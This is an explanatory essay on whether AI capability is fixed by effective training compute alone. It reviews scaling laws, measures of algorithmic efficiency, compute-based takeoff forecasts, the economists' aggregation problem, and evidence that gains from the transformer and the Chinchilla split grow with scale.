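# Is AI capability a function of effective training compute alone?

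## Training compute, scaling laws and the idea of effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. More of it has usually produced a more capable model, so people who forecast AI progress tend to start there. Methods also improve, so a developer today can match an older model with far less computation. Many forecasters therefore multiply the number of operations by a factor for better methods and data, call the product effective compute, and use it to predict what AI systems will be able to do. Some well-known estimates of how quickly AI could take over human work rely on that last step, which is sound only if effective compute alone determines what a system can do.

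### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It learns from text that developers have cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The usual shortcut for counting appears in the work of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C comes to

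C ≈ 6 × N × D

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The shortcut puts its training compute at 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, also reports operation-by-operation counts for six models of different sizes. These totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the shortcut's estimates, a difference that hardly matters when the amounts of compute being compared differ by factors of thousands.

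In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training is everything afterwards, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Pretraining used to account for most training compute. In a joint essay, writers from Google DeepMind and the research organisation Epoch AI put its share at 90–99% when legislators drafted the EU AI Act.

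Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so a lower loss is better. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the right token typically received a probability of about 13.5%.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power law in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, provided the developer chose the model size well and had enough data. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The model's shape, such as its depth or width, made little difference.

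Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. The field largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that this was a poor way to use compute. From more than 400 training runs, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink over a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be and so distorted the apparent value of extra data. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also very small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024)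 points out that Kaplan's team had also left out the parameters that encode vocabulary and word position, along with the compute used for them. Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

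To describe their results, Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula that has since become standard:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the number of parameters N grows. The third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks as the number of tokens D grows. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

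The constants in the original paper (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself, whereas the old ones implied about 70. A later rereading of the published data, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), also supports the main result that parameters and tokens should grow in step, but with a margin of error more than forty times wider than Hoffmann and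 colleagues had reported.

The corrected formula shows that Gopher was trained on too little text. A model with Gopher's parameters and tokens has a penalty of 0.050 for its size and 0.132 for its data, for a loss of about 2.00. With Chinchilla's split, the penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, and the loss is about 1.97. Making Gopher even larger would have helped little, because it would have reduced only the 0.050 size penalty.

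How does a formula with two inputs become a formula with one? *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out most of the algebra. Fix the budget C, replace D with C/(6N), and look for the N that gives the lowest loss. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are nearly equal, that second exponent is close to zero and the ratio barely moves. Put the best N and D back into the formula and both penalties shrink at the same rate, which leaves

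L(C) = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β)

and K is another constant. With the corrected values γ is about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of whatever loss lies above E. For a developer who always splits the budget in the best way, compute alone fixes the loss.

Developers often have good reason to split training compute differently between model size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may train a small model on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. The scaling law is also supported only by the training runs it was fitted to. Different experimental conditions can produce different slopes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical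 model, not a universal theorem.

### Putting better methods into the same unit

Scaling laws describe what happens when compute grows and methods stay the same. To measure how much methods had improved, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared the compute that different designs needed to reach the same result. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet scored 79.1% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, which works out to a halving every 16 months. A factor of 22 came from making fewer passes through the training images, and a factor of 2 came from using less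 compute per pass.

Hernandez and Brown observed that gains of this kind multiply with gains in hardware, and they already used the phrase "effective training compute". They estimated that it had grown by a factor of 7.5 million for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, while the physical compute in such experiments had grown by a factor of 300,000. They credited the 25-fold difference to better algorithms. They wrote that it was unclear how far the trend would carry over to other AI tasks. Their method was also limited to measuring progress in matching AlexNet, so it could not measure new capabilities, which they thought were probably a larger part of progress than more efficient versions of old ones.

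The general version of their measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one takes 10²⁴, the compute-equivalent gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this factor, so 10²⁴ FLOP of training with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP, measured against the old method. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes this as a graph of capability against training compute, where a better method shifts the whole line to the left.

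Software progress includes any fall in the compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from better training methods or better data. The essay's author suspects that better data accounts for most of it. The pace is very uncertain, with published estimates ranging from a factor of about 1.1 to 300 per year. The author guesses about 10 per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

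If the developer in the example uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method, that equals 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP only if the factor of 3 still holds at this larger scale, and it may not. For example, the switch from Kaplan's way of splitting the budget to Chinchilla's is also an improvement in method, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts its compute-equivalent gain at 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM, a much larger Google model.

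The appeal of the unit is easy to understand all the same. Is a 10% improvement on a mathematics test worth more or less than a 10% improvement on a test of factual knowledge? There is no obvious way to tell. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted what they called a common currency for such comparisons, and they chose training compute. Their procedure has four steps:

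1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the improvement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the new score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues measured the gain from techniques that developers add after the main training run, expressed as the multiple of training compute that would produce the same improvement. Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had needed about 20 times more training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. But gains varied widely by task. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, the gain was above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language tests, and zero on many others. Davidson and colleagues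 warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, and that any such figure is relative to a particular family of models.

The joint essay from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers lists three reasons compute appeals to policymakers: developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable across organisations. The EU AI Act and President Biden's now-defunct executive order both relied on physical compute. A fixed physical threshold lets through stronger models each year as methods improve. According to the essay, regulators could deal with better pretraining algorithms by updating the threshold periodically, which amounts to correcting for effective compute manually. The essay expresses more concern about newer kinds of post-training, where a FLOP can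 add far more capability than it does in pretraining.

AI companies make estimates in the same terms. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic estimated that post-training improvements are worth a factor of 3 per year. It called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it. The figure appears in the table of estimates compiled for the Epoch AI newsletter.

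### From effective compute to a forecast

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report used the idea to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. According to Tom Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra asked how much compute it would have taken to train a transformative AI system, one able to speed up economic growth about tenfold, with the algorithms of 2020. She based her estimates on comparisons with biological systems and on trends in machine learning. Because algorithms would improve, she measured future training runs in "2020-FLOP", the number of operations that the same result would have taken with 2020 methods. This is effective compute with 2020 as the reference date. The forecast arrival date is the year in which the largest training run passes the requirement.

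Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended the method to a different question. Once AI can automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, how long until it can automate all of them? He weighted tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020, and he counted a task only if putting AI to work on it would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year of adjustment. The framework's basic equation is

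effective compute = software × physical compute

Physical compute is the money spent on a training run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the continuous growth rates of spending, hardware and software add. In one of Davidson's illustrations, spending grows at 30% a year while hardware and software each improve at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, and a millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

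Davidson's best guess was that AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and 100% at 10³⁶. The upper figure is ten times Cotra's median requirement, because Davidson considered performing every cognitive task harder than transforming the economy. He based the 10,000-fold gap between the two figures on some loosely related evidence, such as the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and the relation between brain size and intelligence, and he thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was plausible.

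He estimated that human investment alone would increase effective compute about tenfold every two years, so crossing the gap would take eight years. In his full model, AI takes over more of the work of improving chips and algorithms as effective compute rises. AI also enlarges the economy that pays for training runs, and both effects make effective compute grow faster still. With his best-guess inputs, the crossing takes about five years. When he varied the inputs over the ranges he considered plausible, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

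Davidson explains the link between compute and tasks with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human tasks form a landscape of lowlands and peaks and AI is a rising tide. Arithmetic and chess went underwater long ago, while science and art are still above the surface. Each task's height is the effective compute it requires, and the water level is the same across the whole landscape.

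The framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train such a system with 2020 ideas, given a few years of experimentation, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. It also assumes that progress happens by improving and scaling up methods within the current paradigm of machine learning, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". He lists as a limitation that the framework treats software and compute as inputs to AI development, "but not data/environments". An environment is a set of tasks on which an AI model can practise and receive a score. A shortage of suitable text or practice tasks can therefore slow progress in the framework only if the forecaster has already allowed for it in the software factor or the compute requirement.

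## What must be true for one number to fix capability

Davidson's image of a tide rising over a landscape of tasks works only if the water is at the same height everywhere. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, states the assumption more bluntly, as more effective compute means more intelligence. Either wording could cover several claims, some nearly impossible to deny and one very strong.

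### The exact claim

The strong claim is that some rule turns a system's training compute, methods and data into a single number E, and that E settles how well the system does at everything. (This E has nothing to do with the E in the loss formula.) For every task i,

score on task i = fᵢ(E)

where each task has its own curve fᵢ. Arithmetic may improve early and legal work late. But any two systems with the same E must do equally well on every task, provided they have the same tools and the same inference compute, which is the compute spent when someone uses the model. It makes no difference whether one developer reached that E with old methods and a huge budget and another with new methods and a small one. Chance plays some part in training, so "equally well" has to mean as close as two runs of the same recipe would come.

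E doesn't need a natural unit. If we replace it with its logarithm and adjust the curves to match, the claim stays the same. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank AI systems but cannot measure the distances between them. That is a serious problem for measuring how fast capability is growing, but it doesn't affect the exact claim.

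Forecasters usually also assume that effective compute, E, is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write capability as a function of this product. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency then raises capability exactly as much as 1% more compute, so they can use the measured effect of compute to estimate the effect of better algorithms. They warn that this works only if algorithmic progress is "scale-free", meaning that an improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. They also treat data as an input separate from effective compute.

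### Weaker claims that sound similar

Effective compute can be defined as the compute a 2020 recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. Two models with equal effective compute then have equal loss by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This figure is also defined by loss, so it applies to coding or translation only if models with equal loss also perform equally well on those tasks.

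Thomas Larsen, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, complains that people who use effective compute often fail to name the metric, the scale or the reference date. The choice of metric alone can change whether a technique counts as adding effective compute. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it does better on many tasks but no better at predicting text, so the technique adds effective compute only if the metric is task performance. Larsen quotes the definition Anthropic used at the time, which named loss as an example of a metric but did not specify the baseline techniques or the scale. OpenAI's policy called for new safety tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, but did not define the term. Larsen would prefer that companies tie such tests to gains on a simple benchmark.

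A more useful claim is that effective compute predicts average performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a single capability score for each model, then estimates how much less compute later models need to match a given score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's summary of a model's results on many benchmarks, is a score of this type. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate from Epoch's work which implies that ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more points on the index. That estimate could be exactly right even if, of two models with the same index, one were much better at mathematics and the other at languages. An average may be enough for following the general pace of AI, but it is not enough for forecasting when AI will manage the last 20% of cognitive tasks.

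Effective compute may also predict capability only for the kinds of system that developers have built so far. Compute, training text and methods have all grown together, so any one of them would predict the result. Earlier estimates treated algorithmic progress as a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues instead that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes, the move from the older LSTM network design to the transformer and the adoption of Chinchilla's balance of model size and data. Both help more in larger training runs, so steadily growing budgets would make them look like a steady flow of new ideas. Forecasts that assume a steady rate can hold up while budgets keep growing, but if budgets stall, efficiency gains will also fall short of the forecast.

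### Weak separability

Economists faced this problem when they tried to treat many kinds of machine as one quantity called capital. According to Frondel and Schmidt's *Separability*, Masazo Sono in 1945 and Wassily Leontief in 1947 independently introduced what is now called weak separability, the condition under which several inputs can be combined into one index. The rate of exchange between two inputs is how much more of one makes up for losing a little of the other. *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* defines two inputs as separable from a third if this rate does not depend on the third.

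*The Measurement of Capital Aggregates* (Brown, 1980) illustrates the condition with two kinds of machine. Suppose ten workers can make 100 units of output with either three machines of the first kind and one of the second, or two of the first and three of the second. If twenty workers would make 200 units with either set, the two sets are still equivalent and the condition holds. But if twenty workers would make 200 units with one set and only 150 with the other, the condition fails, because the amount of "machinery" in each set depends on the number of workers.

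For AI, the task plays the role of the number of workers. Compute, methods and data can be combined into one index only if the rate at which one substitutes for another is the same for every task. For each task, we can draw a contour line through all the combinations of inputs that earn a given score. If every task has the same contours, we can number them, and that number is E. If the contours for two tasks cross, some pair of systems ties on one task and differs on the other, so no E can exist.

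The condition allows diminishing returns. Data can become less valuable relative to compute as a developer collects more of it, as long as this happens in the same way for every task. Treating better methods as extra compute requires a further condition. *Holothetic Production Functions and Marginal Rate of Technical Substitution* (Sato and Ramachandran, 2014) shows that technical progress can have the same effect as larger scale only if it moves each contour onto another contour.

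Brown reports that the growth economist Robert Solow doubted that real machines would often satisfy weak separability. Solow did identify one kind of case where they might. Different generators all produce electricity, which a factory then combines with labour. The factory's output depends on the generators only through the power they supply, so generating capacity is a perfectly good index. Effective compute would be an equally good index if training first produced one general ability and every task then drew on that ability alone.

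### An example with two skills

Suppose that a system's skills depend on the amount of text it trains on, X, and the amount of practice it gets in environments, V:

coding skill = X^0.5 × V^0.5

reading skill = X^0.9 × V^0.1

A system with X = 100 and V = 1 scores 10 on coding and 63 on reading. A system with X = 10 and V = 10 also scores 10 on coding, but only 10 on reading. An index that determined coding skill would have to give the two systems the same value, so it could not also determine reading skill. This is because text substitutes for practice at a different rate in each skill. A developer who loses 1% of the practice needs 1% more text to maintain coding skill, but only about 0.11% more to maintain reading skill.

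Compute alone fixed loss once the developer had chosen the best balance of model size and data. It doesn't fix capability in the same way, because the best split of the budget between text and practice depends on the skill. Suppose a unit of text and a unit of practice take the same compute and the budget is 100 units. The best split for coding is 50 units of text and 50 of practice, which gives a score of 50 on both coding and reading. The best split for reading is 90 units of text and 10 of practice, which gives 30 on coding and 72 on reading.

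The example also shows how one number can predict the skills of every past system without fixing capability. Suppose every developer so far has used ten units of text for each unit of practice. Systems with 10, 100 and 1,000 units of text then score about 3, 32 and 316 on coding and 8, 79 and 794 on reading, so the amount of text predicts both skills perfectly. If a developer then starts from the middle system and spends all the new money on practice, raising it from 10 units to 1,000, coding skill rises to about 316, the same as for the largest system, but reading skill reaches only about 126.

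The exponents are invented, and both formulas let a developer make up for a shortage of one input with enough of the other. The CES function, a more general formula, can limit this substitution. The argument holds as long as two tasks have different rates of exchange between the inputs.

### What happened when economists used one number

The software factor resembles the Solow residual, a measure of technical progress that Solow introduced in the 1950s. He calculated how much of the growth in output came from more capital and labour, and attributed the rest to technical change. Similarly, software progress is the part of an improvement that extra compute does not explain. Forecasters can always calculate this remainder, but it includes everything they failed to count, such as better data and errors in the compute estimates. A factor calculated for one model on one benchmark is therefore weak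 evidence that the same factor applies anywhere else.

Capital itself caused a longer dispute. Brown describes an attempt by the economist D. G. Champernowne to rank production techniques by how much capital they used. The ranking fails if a technique is the most profitable choice at a low rate of profit, is not at a middling rate, and is again at a high one. Economists eventually agreed that this can happen. When it does, an index of capital may change with the profit rate even though the machines stay the same.

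Franklin Fisher proved a result about capital that is very close to the case of effective compute. He considered firms that own different kinds of capital, with labour free to move to wherever it adds most to total output. Under constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output, he found that the firms' capital can be combined into a single quantity only if each firm's capital is worth a fixed multiple of some standard kind. One capital good must be, in Brown's words, "equivalent in all respects to more of the same capital good". Likewise, a fixed compute multiplier requires a better algorithm to be equivalent in all respects to more compute. Fisher did not expect the condition to hold even roughly for machines, because he thought some technical differences between firms were nothing like differences in quantity.

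Fisher then asked why formulas built on aggregate capital fitted economic data so well. He and his colleagues constructed data that they knew violated the conditions, then fitted the usual formula to it. The formula still predicted wages well as long as labour's share of income stayed roughly constant. In *Aggregation in Production Functions*, Felipe and Fisher (2003) call the aggregation problems insurmountable. Felipe and McCombie (2025) complain in *The Aggregate Production Function* that economists now ignore them.

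Economists might reply that a rough index is often good enough, which is fair when conditions stay close to those in the data. This defence is much weaker for AI forecasts, which have to hold across gaps as wide as Davidson's factor of 10,000.

### The premises and what would refute them

Inferring capability from effective compute requires five premises. One is that ability varies along a single dimension, in which case some index of it would exist, whatever its formula. The other four determine whether a forecaster can calculate that index by multiplying FLOP by a factor. The size of any failure in these premises matters as much as its existence, because a small one would do little harm to a forecast that is already uncertain by factors of a thousand.

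1. A better method is worth a fixed multiple of compute. To test this, researchers can measure the compute-equivalent gain of one method in training runs of several sizes. If the gain is 2 in small runs and 10 in large ones, the premise is false. A forecaster could still build an index, but would have to know how the gain changes with scale.

2. Loss captures everything about pretraining that matters for later tasks. Here loss plays the part of electricity in Solow's example. Two models with equal loss on the same text would refute the premise if they received the same post-training and one was consistently better at some task.

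3. Compute and data can replace each other. A developer who runs short of text must be able to make up for it with a larger model or more passes through the same text. The premise fails if extra compute stops helping at some point while new text still would, or if some task needs a kind of data for which nothing else can stand in.

4. All stages of training count in one currency. A FLOP of reinforcement learning may be worth more than a FLOP of pretraining, but the conversion rate has to be the same for every task. A run that did as much for coding as ten times the pretraining, and nothing for translation, would be a counterexample. The very uneven gains for InstructGPT already point that way. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, which makes the premise hard for outsiders to check.

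5. Ability varies along one dimension. If one system beats another at coding, it must not lose to it at reading. Two systems that trade places from one task to another, by more than repeated runs of the same recipe would differ, refute the premise, even if scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together. Cunningham and colleagues take the possibility seriously enough to model two kinds of capability, one useful for improving algorithms and one for the wider economy. In their model the first can accelerate while the second does not, for instance because the second is short of data.

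## Whether an algorithmic improvement is worth a fixed multiple of compute

If effective compute is a simple product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, a better method must be worth the same multiple of compute in a small run and in one a million times larger. That seems roughly right for many improvements, but it appears badly wrong for the two that contributed most between 2012 and 2023, the move from the LSTM to the transformer and the adoption of Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and data.

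### The gain as a function of compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT replace the single compute-equivalent gain with a function, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C). The improvement is worth a fixed multiple of compute only if f(C) is the same for every C.

When the part of the loss that training can still remove is plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, a scaling law appears as a straight line sloping downwards. A better method's line lies to the left of the old one, and the horizontal distance between them is the compute-equivalent gain. If the lines are parallel, that distance is the same everywhere and the gain is a fixed multiple of compute. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens as compute increases, so the same improvement is worth more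 in a larger run.

The algebra is short. Let the removable loss be a/C^p with the old method and b/C^q with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

When p and q are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is constant. When q is a third larger than p, the gain grows as C^0.25, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.8. If the old method levels off at a loss that the new one can beat, no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one, and the gain has no finite value.

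Most published estimates of software progress assume that it raises the line relating capability to log(compute) without changing the line's slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, models capability as k × log(compute) + b and attributes all software progress to b, the height of the line. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that progress could instead change k, the slope, in which case the compute saved would depend on the level of capability, but it leaves that possibility for future work.

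### What happened when researchers reversed the improvements

Gundlach's team began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time to measure how much it helped. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

Most of the gains were modest. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, was worth a 1.17-fold increase in compute. A newer way of encoding word order was worth a factor of 1.44. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range was worth a factor of 1.87, and replacing an old rule for adjusting the parameters with the modern standard was worth a factor of 1.67.

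Forecasters usually multiply the efficiency gains from separate improvements, so that a gain of 2 and a gain of 3 make 6. The team tested this by building a "retro" transformer that undid four of the improvements at once. Multiplying the four separate gains gave a prediction that the modern version would be 3.55 times more efficient than the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. Over the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

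One explanation is that the parts of a modern design suit one another. An old part may do worse in a new design than it did in its own time, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates what each new part contributed. The size of the shortfall depends on the method of measurement. Fitting lines to many runs gives 1.33 and 7.9, while comparing individual training curves gives 2.7 and 5.9, but all of these figures are well below the products. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers therefore tends to overstate effective compute, even if none of the gains depends on scale.

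The team then trained each design at a range of sizes to measure the slopes. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs covered a similar range. The removable loss fell as C^−0.067 for the LSTM, C^−0.089 for the retro transformer and C^−0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers' lines are nearly parallel, so the four later improvements come close to being fixed multiples of compute. If the small difference in slope is real and persists, it would increase the multiple by a factor of about 1.8 over a millionfold increase in compute. The LSTM's line is much flatter, so the transformer's advantage over it keeps growing with compute.

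### From small runs to the budgets of 2023

At the small scale of the experiments, Gundlach's team could find only a factor of about 76 in total progress. They reached this figure by multiplying the measured 7.9 by rough estimates from other research for better datasets, better tokenization, and mixture-of-experts designs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

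Slopes could explain much of the difference. The team extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a frontier training run in 2023. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to the transformer was worth a factor of 352, and moving from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between model size and data was worth a factor of 3.7. Improvements that they treated as independent of scale added a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, or roughly a factor of 2.1 per year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000 could come from better data, uncounted small innovations, or errors in the slopes.

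These figures revise an earlier version of the paper, which gave a total of 6,930 for the same period. Much of the discussion of the work relies on that earlier version. Anson Ho, in his essay for the Epoch AI newsletter, cites a gain of over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites 21,400. Both also extend the lines to the larger budgets of 2025, so only part of the difference from 3,360 is due to the revision. Forethought also notes, based on the earlier version, that the same improvements would have been worth a factor of only 155 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

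Algorithmic progress has been much slower for developers with small budgets than the usual estimates suggest. Gundlach's team estimates that it amounted to perhaps a factor of 20 over the period at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and that hardware improved by a factor of about 32 in ten years under Moore's law.

### Why Chinchilla's split gains more at larger scale

According to the formula for loss, the gain from Chinchilla's split grows with compute, C, because under Kaplan's advice the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as only C^0.27.

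With the original constants, β is 0.28, so under Kaplan's split the penalty for limited data, B/D^β, falls as C^−0.076, while the penalty for limited model size falls much faster, as C^−0.25. In a large enough run, almost all the removable loss comes from the shortage of text, and adding compute does little to reduce it. Under Chinchilla's split, both penalties fall as C^−0.15, about twice as steeply as the data penalty under Kaplan's. The gain from switching therefore approaches growth proportional to C^0.51, which more than triples it for every tenfold increase in compute.

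The formula Gundlach's team derived puts the gain at about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 9 at 2 × 10²³. They used the original Chinchilla constants, which later work corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain is smaller, about 2.4 at the 2023 budget, but it still grows with scale, eventually as C^0.45.

### How far to trust the slopes

The case for the transformer is weaker because it depends on extrapolating far beyond the data. The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the runs in the earlier version stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP for transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. Reaching 10²² means extending the LSTM line by at least five orders of magnitude, and Ho notes that the dependence on scale might change over that range.

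Small errors in slope produce large errors in the total gain when extrapolated that far. Gundlach's team checked this by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's slopes 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the predicted loss fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measurements, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. So the figure of 3,360 is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The transformer and the Chinchilla split accounted for most of the progress in every scenario.

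The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned learning rates separately for each design. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the one-layer version, and dropout, a standard technique, which raised the LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But they accept that settings they didn't try could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long believed that plain stochastic gradient descent, the older rule for adjusting parameters, was much worse for transformers, until better settings removed most of the difference.

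Other evidence on the transformer is mixed. Gundlach's team cite a study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, and a translation study that found little difference between several designs, including a hybrid of the two. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) examines the translation experiments that introduced the transformer in 2017. In one comparison, a transformer at least matched the best earlier system with about a twentieth of the compute, and in another with about a fiftieth. The earlier systems were not LSTMs trained under matched conditions, so these results confirm a large gain at moderate scale but don't establish whether the transformer has a steeper slope.

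Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models at two sizes. The improvements they had classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. Two sizes are too few to fit a slope, but a penalty that disappears as the model grows is hard to reconcile with a fixed multiple. The result also shows how a developer who tests a valuable method only in small runs could reject it.

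### Mixture of experts

Gundlach's team treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a fixed multiple of compute, but it may not be fixed. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so they can have far more parameters than an ordinary "dense" model for the same computation per token. The team didn't train such models because they are difficult to run at small scale. Instead, it took a constant twofold gain from earlier research, while noting that the gain from newer designs might depend on scale.

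Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. The estimates conflict, because a gain that grows with compute should be smaller at the smaller budget, but both imply that a constant factor of 2 is too low. Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total for 2023 from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, a little over half of 22,000.

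An improvement can also lose value with scale. Forethought mentions research in which filtering training text helps less as compute grows and eventually does harm. A forecaster who takes a factor from small experiments could therefore overestimate or underestimate the improvement's value at larger scales.

### The same models, two rates of progress

If gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach's team illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays twofold when measured against a dense transformer.

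Nobody invents a new method during this series. The 63% comes entirely from larger budgets, where the transformer and LSTM lines are further apart. A developer could keep recording rapid algorithmic progress against the LSTM for as long as budgets grew, without finding a method better than the one already in use. The second rate of zero depends on the assumption about mixture of experts. If the gain from mixture of experts actually grows with scale, the second rate would also be above zero, though still different from the first.

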